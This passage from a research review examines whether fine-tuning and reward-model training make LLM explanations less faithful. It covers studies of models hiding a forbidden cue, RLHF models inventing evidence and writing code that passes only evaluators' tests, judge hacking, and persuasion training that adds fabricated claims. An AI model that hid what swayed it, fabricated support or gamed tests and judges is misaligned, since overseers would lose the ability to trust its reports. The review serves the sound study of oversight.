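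In one opinion piece about start-ups, the edited model dropped the heading "The Myopia of Cash Flow Positivity" and a rhetorical question but kept the argument that a company can have a positive cash flow without paying its founder a living wage. Other texts lost detail or became ungrammatical. Across 60 comparisons, human evaluators rated the edited texts equally relevant but half a point less fluent on a five-point scale. Style and content were therefore partly separable, although the edit also made the writing somewhat worse.

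Anand and colleagues repeated the edit at successive stages of two training recipes. For Tülu 3, it cut Pangram's detection rate by 12 to 59 percentage points after SFT, depending on the type of text, but by at most 12 points after DPO. They take this as a sign that the style is generally strongest after SFT, but the drops don't show how much style each stage added. Pangram still flagged 99% of the final Tülu model's unedited texts, so the small drop after DPO means that removing one direction no longer removes the style. Results for the other recipe, OLMo-3, were mixed. The edit raised the detection rate on news articles by 23 points after SFT, and it lowered the rate on scientific abstracts more after DPO than after SFT.

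*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) provides more direct evidence about timing. Two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, wrote very short stories at each stage of training, and a pretrained model from the other family scored each story. The table gives the scoring model's average surprise per token, measured in the same way as the SFT loss.

| Stage | OLMo-2 stories | Zephyr stories |
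|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.915 | 2.105 |
| After SFT | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower |
| After DPO | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower |
| After a final stage of reinforcement learning | 7.7% lower | – |

For Zephyr, the outside reader model gave a typical token a probability of about 12% before tuning and 21% after SFT. Almost all of the increase occurred during SFT, the imitation stage. The stories did not become more predictable to this reader model after DPO, although typicality bias in the preference data should have made them so. Each family's own trained model did assign the DPO stories higher probability than the SFT ones, so preference training may have strengthened patterns specific to the family.

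The same models also served as judges, because a model that learns to write predictably might also learn to reward predictable writing. Each version compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family and chose the better story in each pair. After training, no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point. But the experiment used only ten prompts, so the data cannot rule out a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

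Other behaviours changed more. When asked which story was more creative, Zephyr's pretrained version chose the original over a scrambled copy 88% of the time. The SFT version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

A cleaner test would use stories of equal quality that differ only in predictability, but Nik Khah and Bahreini could not reliably produce them. Making the model's word choices more random made the stories less predictable, but some of them contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing how each story was generated, and preferred the more predictable story in six. This supports the suspicion that estimates of typicality bias partly reflect a preference for quality.

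These models are small and write fiction, which has no sources to cite or decisions to explain. Predictability may also take a different form in explanations than in stories, since explanations rely more on fixed forms such as numbered steps.

### Reasoning examples with damaged content

Worked solutions are better for testing what a model learns from an explanation, because researchers can damage the content without changing the form. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using about 4,600 long maths solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ. They damaged the solutions in different ways, fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version, and measured accuracy on four maths tests.

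| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions that reached wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

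The collapse with fully random digits shows that the paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", is too strong. Small differences in the table mean little, since two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 problems. But the two kinds of damage had very different effects. A model could learn from solutions full of false arithmetic as long as each step followed from the one before, but it learned almost nothing useful from valid steps in the wrong order.

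"Structure" here means the logical order of the argument, not just its formatting. The models trained on disordered steps learned the surface features of careful reasoning but not its order. After training on shuffled steps, one model began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Another model, trained on solutions with two-thirds of the steps deleted, used such words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote responses nine times as long, but its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

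Removing the sentences with these words from otherwise correct solutions lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. The phrase "Wait, let me check" is therefore poor evidence that a model has checked anything. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, not faithfulness, so they did not establish whether the written steps led to the models' answers.

Their results also qualify the 2023 pessimism about imitation. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on 17,000 correct examples from DeepSeek-R1 raised its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 16.7% to 56.7%. Imitation improved the answers as well as the style, but this model was far more capable than the early imitators. Gudibande and colleagues had found that a stronger starting model helped much more than extra imitation data.

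Even with correct examples, better imitation does not always mean better reasoning. For *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions to the same set of about 500,000 maths problems from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Four smaller models learned to predict DeepSeek-R1's solutions more closely, with a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 per token compared with about 0.6 for gpt-oss-120b's, but they solved fewer new problems after training on DeepSeek-R1's. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.5% after imitating DeepSeek-R1 and 50.5% after imitating gpt-oss-120b.

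Part of the reason is that most tokens in a solution are easy to predict. After training on the DeepSeek-R1 data, about 75% of tokens had a loss below 0.1, meaning the model already gave them a probability above 90%. The tokens that were still hard to predict tended to mark a turn in the argument, such as "Thus" or "Perhaps". DeepSeek-R1's solutions also switched between ideas more often without developing them, and the models trained to imitate them did the same. Removing the solutions that switched most often this way raised average accuracy by up to 3.6 points.

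### Measuring whether explanations mention what mattered

Imitation could improve a model's answers and still make its explanations less faithful, because the examples it learns from give someone else's reasons. The broadest comparison, by Siegel and colleagues, covers 75 models: 34 pretrained models, the tuned version of each, and seven commercial models.

The researchers inserted random adjectives and adverbs into common-sense questions and kept the most natural-sounding 5% of the results. In one case, a teacher was warning her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the question was whether she was trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model answered that the text left this open. When the question said "exultantly enjoy", the model answered that the text contradicted this. Its explanation mentioned the word "exultantly", so it was faithful by this test.

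Each insertion gives two yes-or-no results: whether the answer changed, and whether the new explanation contains the inserted word. The phi-CCT, short for phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test, is the correlation between them. Let $a$ be the number of insertions that changed the answer and appear in the explanation, and $b$ the number that changed it and do not appear. Let $c$ and $d$ be the same two counts for insertions that left the answer unchanged. Then

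$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

The score is 1 if explanations mention every word that changed an answer and no others, and 0 if whether a word is mentioned is unrelated to its influence on the answer. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 insertions change the answer, and the model can write long or short explanations.

| | Long explanations | Short explanations |
|---|---|---|
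| Answer changed, word mentioned ($a$) | 30 | 20 |
| Answer changed, word not mentioned ($b$) | 20 | 30 |
| Answer unchanged, word mentioned ($c$) | 190 | 38 |
| Answer unchanged, word not mentioned ($d$) | 760 | 912 |
| phi-CCT | 0.21 | 0.34 |

For the long explanations, the calculation is

$$\phi = \frac{30 \times 760 - 20 \times 190}{\sqrt{50 \times 950 \times 220 \times 780}} \approx \frac{19{,}000}{90{,}283} \approx 0.21.$$

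The long explanations mention 60% of the words that mattered and 20% of those that did not. For the short ones, the figures are 40% and 4%. The long explanations reveal more of the real influences, and the gap between their two rates is slightly wider, but they score lower. The reason is clearer when the formula uses the rates. If $H$ is the share of influential words mentioned, $F$ is the share of other words mentioned, and $k$ is the ratio of influential insertions to the rest, then

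$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(H-F)}{\sqrt{(kH+F)\,\big(k(1-H)+1-F\big)}}.$$

When $k$ is small, $F$ dominates the first bracket, so unnecessary mentions lower the score sharply. In the study, influential words were often even rarer than in this example. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of insertions changed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answer.

Siegel and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the F-AUROC. They asked each tuned model for explanations at several levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plotted $H$ against $F$. The area under the curve is 0.5 if the explanations carry no information about influence and 1 if they are perfect. This area does not depend on how rare influential words are.

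### Pretrained and tuned models compared

Tuning had no consistent effect on phi-CCT scores, which were higher for tuned models on multiple-choice common-sense questions but higher for pretrained models on questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

Verbosity seems to explain much of this. Each prompt included ten human-written explanations, and the pretrained models wrote explanations of about the same length. When the human examples were shorter than the tuned models' usual explanations, the pretrained models mentioned fewer inserted words of both kinds, and when the examples were longer, they mentioned more. Among Qwen models of the same size, the pretrained and tuned versions often fell on the same curve of $H$ against $F$. In these cases, tuning changed how much the explanations included but did not clearly change how well they picked out the words that mattered.

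The comparison does not isolate imitation, because many of the tuned models had also been through preference optimisation, and the pretrained models were also imitating human explanations, from examples in the prompt. The test misses synonyms and covers only single adjectives and adverbs. Within those limits, the results show no sign that tuning in general makes explanations less faithful.

The clearest trend was that larger models in the same family gave more faithful explanations. Faithfulness also rose with accuracy on the questions. These results are evidence against the simple view that explanations become more polished and less faithful as models improve. They do not show that tuning helps, because larger models have not necessarily had more tuning.

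Siegel and colleagues offer a less reassuring explanation for the trend. Common-sense questions often have one natural route to the answer, and a capable model may take it while separately learning to write explanations that people find plausible. The explanations would then be faithful by coincidence, and would stop being faithful when the model relied on something that people would not expect or approve of, such as the quiz page in the Venus example. To test this, they suggest using questions with several plausible routes to the answer and making changes that affect only some of those routes.

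Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide evidence that coincidence is not the whole explanation. They gave 18 models descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted what it would answer about a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

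$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Explanations from a different model that gave the same answer were less useful, even when that model was stronger. If explanations were only plausible reasons for an answer, the stronger model's explanations should have been equally useful.

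Mayne and colleagues found a weaker link between model size and faithfulness. Faithfulness rose steadily from smaller to larger Qwen 3 models but showed no clear pattern among commercial models, so the gains may level off once a model is moderately capable. They also found that 15.1% of the smallest Qwen 3 model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, compared with 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

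In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A rater who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to mark the explanation down.

### Imitating explanations of the model's own decisions

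SFT could make explanations more faithful if the training examples described what the model had relied on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built such examples for two tuned models, Tulu-2 7B and 13B. They blanked out each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, and trained the model to give that word as its explanation. In "I hate waking up early", which the model had classed as negative, the word was "hate". *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes similar training with inserted words.

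Doi and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if removing the word it named changed the model's answer. On short posts labelled as positive or negative, the share of the 7B model's explanations that were faithful rose from 12% to 30% after fine-tuning. They also trained models to blank out the decisive word or to replace it so that the answer would flip. Across three tasks, three forms of explanation and two models, faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 cases.

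For comparison, the team trained the same models on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations. Faithfulness then fell in 12 of the 18 cases, and most of the gains in the others were small.

The test favours the method because it closely resembles the way the researchers chose the training examples. However, training on one form of explanation also improved the others, so the models had learned more than a fixed response to one instruction. One-word explanations are far simpler than the reasons a chatbot usually gives. Often no single word had decided the answer, and even the examples that Doi and colleagues built for the 7B model passed the test only about a third of the time.

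## Training against a reward model: does the explanation come loose from the evidence?

Comparing pretrained with tuned models cannot isolate the effect of the reward. A more direct test is to steer one tuned model with a reward model's scores and check whether its explanations still mention what influenced its answers. Ferreira and colleagues did this with prompts that contain a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

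### A cue that the model may not use

In their first task, Math Book, the model answers multiple-choice word problems. Each prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. The prompt then tells the model not to use the solutions.

One problem asks how long Roy needs to take five tablets if he takes one every 15 minutes. Without the solution in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model in the main experiment, multiplied five by 15 and answered 75 minutes. With the solution in the prompt, it explained that Roy takes the first tablet at minute 0 and the fifth at minute 60, and correctly answered 60. The explanation printed in the paper is sound arithmetic, but it does not mention the solution in the prompt.

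In the second task, BiasQA, the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. In one example, a dental assistant tells a patient that "she" or "he" will start the procedure soon. The model is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about professions, so the profession is the forbidden cue. Neither pronoun is correct, and the researchers record how often the model chooses the stereotypical one.

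Every prompt has a second version without the cue. In Math Book, the solution to an unrelated problem replaces the useful one, and in BiasQA a neutral word such as "person" replaces the profession. The difference in answers between the two versions measures how much the model relies on the cue. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges whether each response's explanation mentions using the cue, and the acknowledgement rate is the share of responses where it does. If the explanations were faithful, they would often mention using a cue that changed many answers.

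### What an admission costs

To see how a reward model treats admissions, the team had Llama 3.3 70B write three responses to each of 200 maths problems: a wrong one, a right one that didn't mention the book, and a right one that admitted using it. A Skywork reward model built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored both kinds of right answer above the wrong ones, but it scored right answers lower when they admitted using the book. When the team removed the instruction from the prompt, right answers scored well with or without the admission.

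The reward model was therefore enforcing the instruction, which is reasonable, but it could do so only against responses that admitted breaking it.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Best-of-N shows the effect of the reward model's choices without any training. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B with the Gemma-based reward model. The first two numeric columns show accuracy for Math Book and the rate of stereotypical answers for BiasQA.

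| | With the cue | Without the cue | Gap | Acknowledgement rate with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, one response | 75.2% | 56.4% | 18.8 points | 2.7% |
| Math Book, best of 16 | 93.6% | 78.6% | 15.0 points | 1.7% |
| BiasQA, one response | 56.7% | 49.1% | 7.6 points | 23.3% |
| BiasQA, best of 16 | 72.4% | 51.5% | 20.9 points | 30.3% |

Before any selection, the printed solution raised Math Book accuracy by 18.8 points, but only 2.7% of explanations mentioned using it. Selection then raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the acknowledgement rate to 1.7%. Ferreira and colleagues read this as a reward model encouraging unfaithful explanations, but these two changes are weak evidence for that. Accuracy without the solution rose even more, because a reward model that scores good maths highly selects correct answers however they were reached. The drop in acknowledgements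 was about three responses out of 254, which is within the variation between repeated runs.

After selection, the accuracy gap between the versions with and without the solution shrank. Accuracy with the solution was close to its ceiling, so the smaller gap does not mean that the solution mattered less. Without the solution, a single response was wrong 43.6% of the time, and adding the solution removed 43% of those errors. After selection, 21.4% of answers were still wrong without the solution, and adding it removed 70% of those errors. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which had more room to improve, the gap grew from 11.8 points to 17.5.

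BiasQA shows reliance on the cue more clearly. Selection increased stereotypical answers by 15.7 points when the prompt named a profession and by 2.4 points when it did not. Naming the profession also raised the acknowledgement rate, by 13.5 points before selection and 22.2 points after it, so in total the acknowledgements kept up with the cue's effect on the answers.

The researchers also compared responses one by one, because totals cannot show whether the admissions and the stereotypical answers occurred in the same responses. They called an explanation unfaithful if the answer matched the cue, the answer stopped matching when the cue was removed, and the explanation did not admit using the cue. By this measure, unfaithful explanations became steadily more common as N increased, in both tasks and with both reward models.

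### Training with DPO

The team then trained the model with DPO on pairs that the reward model had chosen. The next table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations before and after training. "Single" refers to the response the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token, and "majority" refers to what most of 16 sampled responses did. The second reward model is also from Skywork and is built on Llama 3.1 8B.

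| | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| After DPO, Gemma-based reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| After DPO, Llama-based reward model | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |

On BiasQA, unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% (from about 43 to about 66 of the 315 test sentences) with the Gemma-based reward model. They did not rise with the Llama-based one, and the majority figure fell. On Math Book, both reward models raised the majority figure by almost 7 points but changed the single-response figure by at most 2.4 points.

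Some of the cases in the table are probably arbitrary changes that any rewording of the prompt could have caused. Before DPO, naming the profession raised the rate of stereotypical single responses by only 4.8 points, yet 13.7% of explanations counted as unfaithful. At least 8.9% of sentences must therefore have changed in the opposite direction, with the stereotypical pronoun appearing only when the profession was absent, which a stereotype does not explain. Arbitrary changes in opposite directions cancel out in the net effect of the profession. That effect rose from 4.8 points to 17.6 after DPO with the Gemma-based reward model, so reliance increased more than the table suggests. The effect of the profession on admissions rose much less, from 12.1 points to 16.7.

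The sentence about the dental assistant is an example of such a change. Before DPO, the model chose "she", and its stated reason was that many cultures associate explaining things with women, which at least hints at a stereotype. After DPO, it still chose "she", but the stated reason was now that modern formal English increasingly uses "she" as the default pronoun. When the sentence mentioned only a "person", the original model had chosen "he" as the traditional default.

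Training did not always make the explanations more polished. On the tablet problem, the DPO model added 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 to get 150 minutes, found that this matched none of the options, and decided to "take the final answer from given data without summing". It then answered 60. A careful reader would notice a flaw in that argument, although it contains no explicit statement that the data came from the forbidden solution.

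### Telling the reward model what moved the answer

For each response, Ferreira and colleagues also sample an answer to the same prompt without the cue, to give the reward model the information it lacks. If the two answers differ, they add a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before scoring it. The reward model can then penalise the breach even if the model's explanation left it out.

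A stricter version adds the sentence only if the first answer matches the cue and the second does not. This avoids flagging responses whose answers changed for some other reason, as when the answer moves from one wrong option to another. But it requires knowing which answer the cue points to, and in Math Book that means knowing the correct answer.

In best-of-16 selection with the Gemma-based reward model, the stricter version closed 41% of the gap between prompts with and without the cue in Math Book, and 71% in BiasQA. The simpler version closed 9% and 32%, respectively. Adding the sentence to every response did little, so the improvement came from the information, not the wording.

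The results after DPO were less consistent. The table shows how much each version changed the share of unfaithful explanations, in percentage points, compared with DPO on the ordinary reward.

| Reward model and version of the repair | Math Book, single | Math Book, majority | BiasQA, single | BiasQA, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-based, any change of answer | +1.1 | +1.3 | −10.1 | −17.5 |
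| Gemma-based, change away from the cue | −3.6 | −1.4 | −8.5 | −13.3 |
| Llama-based, any change of answer | −1.2 | −0.4 | −5.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama-based, change away from the cue | −2.9 | −2.4 | −5.8 | −5.9 |

On BiasQA, the repair reduced unfaithful explanations to below their pre-DPO level. On Math Book, the majority figure stayed between 31.6% and 35.2%, still above the untrained model's 27.2%. This is probably because the reward model scores right answers above wrong ones even when the response says it used the book. A response with the added sentence loses some reward but can still score higher than an honest wrong answer. In BiasQA neither pronoun is correct, so choosing the other one loses no reward.

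The repair also more directly penalises using the cue than hiding it. The researchers added the sentence to every flagged response, including any that already admitted using the cue, so an admission earned no bonus. On Math Book, about 3% to 5% of single responses admitted using the book after the repair, similar to the rate after ordinary DPO. A developer who wants the model to disclose its reasons, and not just avoid certain ones, would need a reward that distinguishes flagged responses that admit using the cue from those that don't.

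The extra computation is small, but someone has to know the cue in advance and write a version of the prompt without it. This is easy when the cue is a block of printed solutions, but hard for most of the things that influence a chatbot's answer. Ferreira and colleagues suggest giving a language model a list of protected features to find and remove. Pan and colleagues use the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's preference for plausible explanations over faithful ones. They doubt that reward design alone can remove it, because every current measure of faithfulness is based on behaviour rather than directly on the computation.

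### How far the forbidden-cue result reaches

The prompts deliberately created a conflict by forbidding use of the cue, and the reward model stopped penalising admissions when the researchers removed that instruction. Most requests to a chatbot contain no such ban, so the result applies best to cases where there is a reason to hide what influenced an answer, such as leaked answers, private data or a stereotype. For ordinary requests, the best hint of a similar penalty is Chua and Evans's finding that a model judge scored admissions lower even without a warning against the cue.

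Llama 3.3 70B judged which responses contained an admission, and its errors add uncertainty. When the researchers labelled 100 responses by hand for each task, its labels matched theirs on 95% for Math Book and 79% for BiasQA. The 5% disagreement on Math Book is larger than the acknowledgement rates for that task in the best-of-16 table, so small changes in those rates mean little. On BiasQA, the model tended to label responses as admitting stereotyping when the researchers saw no admission, so the true share of unfaithful explanations may be higher than reported.

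Both trained models are small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and DPO used a single batch of responses. The smaller model showed a stronger version of the same pattern on Math Book, with the majority figure rising from 21.1% to 39.9% under both reward models. A model that keeps generating new responses for the reward model to score, as in PPO, would have more opportunity to learn which omissions raise its score. Ferreira and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

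They also tested whether the repair carries over to a new subject by asking the models trained on Math Book 300 about software principles, using the same question format. The stricter version reduced reliance on the printed solutions in three of four comparisons, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs, and admissions stayed at around 2% or less.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

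A convincing explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful, since the model may really have relied on the bad reasons it gives. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against a reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes people worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. It did not test whether the model's arguments reported what had led to its answers.

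One task was reading comprehension. A version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task was programming. A 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

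The team trained both models with PPO. For reading, it used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, it rewarded any program that passed the two easiest available tests, because students in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple cases.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
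|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Lack of effort by the evaluators does not explain the result, because they earned more for correct decisions, used the full three minutes on the reading task for outputs from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

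In its arguments on the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, it once supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with what looked like quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed, citing the statistics as the reason. In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the passage that did not establish its answer. These are harder to catch because a reader who looks them up will find them.

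On programming tasks, the model learned to write code that passes the sort of tests people write. One program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for one written before training. The worse program still passed all the evaluators' own tests, while the better one often failed the first. The trained model's code was also more tangled, so students relied on testing it instead of reading it. This part of the study is evidence about how correct an output looks, not about explanations, since the outputs were programs.

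Wen and colleagues ran a control to test whether the reward caused the problem. They trained the models on the real goal, a correct answer for reading and a pass on every test for programming, and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "not sure", because the reward had not encouraged the model to argue well. The persuasive errors therefore depended on what the reward measured, rather than following automatically from reinforcement learning.

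### The missing story

The evidence from the reading task is weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran the code for the reading task with the general reward model. They reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, and then looked for the cause.

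During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. In the re-runs, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

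Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. They conclude that the missing text had caused all of the reward hacking, but another of their runs contradicts this. When they hid the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to stop the fall, and access to the story then made the large gain possible.

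The new prompts may also matter because they describe a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. This directly defends against the invented evidence that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators, so the corrected experiment tests more than the effect of supplying the full text.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they left the information out by design, because people who evaluate long texts also work with limited information. Some raters judge answers without opening the sources, and the original experiment represents their situation fairly. But the original paper calls its training a standard pipeline and does not mention that the story was missing. The reading task supports a narrower claim, that training against a reward model that cannot see the source may teach a model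 to argue convincingly without it. The task provides little evidence about a reward model that has the passage in its prompt.

The critique is also incomplete, since it re-ran only one of the three settings and repeated none of the human evaluations. It affects the programming result less, because the experiment's code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. But that code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that students found hard to read.

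### Other rewards that favour convincing text

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure the indifference to truth that DeVilling described, partly with 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. Training on human feedback significantly increased this indifference. The paper's categories include unverified claims, which lack source support, and paltering, which is misleading people with literally true statements. Asking a model to reason step by step also increased paltering and empty rhetoric.

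The incentive is plainer when persuasion is the explicit goal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) trained a reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be and used it to choose among at least 12 candidates at each turn of a conversation. It found that training for persuasion could make a chatbot substantially more persuasive to real people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models solely to shift the beliefs of a simulated listener. On a test set drawn from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, a model facing a stubborn listener invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 steps.

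Developers of ordinary chatbots do not usually set persuasion as the goal, so these experiments show what happens when a model is rewarded only for convincing people. Training against a model judge is closer to common practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge became steadily less accurate as the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. Training the model through debate kept accuracy at its peak, although the difference was small in absolute terms.

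*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) adds a comparison with a reward for correct answers. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged maths solutions written by a model with 1.5 billion. One solution it accepted read smoothly until the last sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. Training on the judge's verdicts left the smaller model's accuracy flat, while 150 steps of training on the known answers raised it by 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6). A model with half a billion parameters made no detectable progress under either reward, so its failure to improve cannot be attributed to the judge.

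## Rewarding only the answer: what happens to explanations and citations

In the Math Book experiment, the reward model gave lower scores to correct answers when the explanation contained an admission that the forbidden solution was used. An answer-only reward neither penalises nor credits such an admission, because it depends only on the answer. Two responses with the same answer earn the same reward, even if only one contains an admission that a cue led to it. Any change in the explanations is then a side effect of learning to answer correctly.

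Chua and Evans suggest that this side effect could be good. A model may answer more accurately if it writes down everything relevant, which can include the cue, before it decides. For example, if a prompt says that a professor favours one option, the model can weigh the professor's expertise against the weak arguments for that option. A penalty for long responses could have the opposite effect by teaching the model to leave steps unwritten.

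### How often models admit that a cue swayed them

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, with conventional models from the same developers. The DeepSeek pair is the most useful comparison because R1 and V3 share a pretrained model, and R1's later training relied mainly on rewards for the answer alone. The models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A response counted as an admission only if it said that the cue had influenced the choice, not if it just repeated the cue.

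The table covers six of the seven cues and shows what share of the responses that switched to the cued answer included an admission. For the black-square cue, the prompt began with easy examples in which a square marked the right option, then placed a square beside an option that could be wrong in the real question. The inserted-answer cue placed an answer in the conversation as if the model had already given it.

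| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, conventional | Qwen, reasoning | Qwen, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 59% | 7% | 68% | 13% | 47% | 5% |
| Black square | 25% | 1% | 35% | 1% | 17% | 1% |
| Long argument for an option | 34% | 0% | 47% | 1% | 16% | 1% |
| Example with a wrong answer | 25% | 0% | 49% | 2% | 14% | 0% |
| Inserted answer | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
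| "Are you sure?" from the user | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The reasoning models mentioned the professor's influence far more often than the conventional ones did. But R1's rate varied by cue, from 59% for the professor to 25% for the black square and zero when the user questioned its answer. Chua and Evans suspect that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others.

The reasoning models' chains of thought were often two to five times as long, so they may have mentioned more of everything. Chua and Evans therefore also looked at admissions in cases where the cue had not changed the answer. When R1 said that the professor had swayed it, the cue really had switched its answer 63% of the time. For the Gemini reasoning model, the figure was only 24%. The F1 score combines the two kinds of accuracy:

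$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $R$ is the share of real switches that the model admits and $P$ is the share of its admissions that match a real switch. For the professor cue, R1 scores 0.61 and Gemini 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the best conventional model. Admissions made at random, at the same rates, would have scored 0.23 for R1 and 0.11 for Gemini. The reasoning models stay ahead on this measure, but Gemini's 68% in the table makes its explanations look more accurate than they are.

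### Is the reward responsible?

Reasoning models differ from conventional ones in more than their reward, and R1's training also included some reward modelling for harmlessness. DeepSeek also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's chains of thought. That model mentioned the professor's influence 48% of the time, against 8% for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. Imitation can therefore transfer much of this behaviour, even if answer-only rewards first produced it in R1. Less of it transferred for the black square, whose influence the fine-tuned Llama mentioned in 9% of cases and R1 in 25%.

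In the other test of the reward, GPT-4o stood in for a reward model and tended to give higher scores to responses without an admission. These responses won more often for every cue, in 65% to 100% of decided pairs, but how much more often is uncertain. Some of the rates rest on very few pairs, and one has a margin of error of 39 points. The paper also reports an overall rate of 71% for the Qwen model, which is lower than all four of that model's rates by cue (84% to 100%), so the two sets of figures cannot describe the same pairs.

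*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, and also measured the effect of training. The models often admitted using a hint less than 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer raised this rate at first, but the gains then levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model did not become more likely to mention them.
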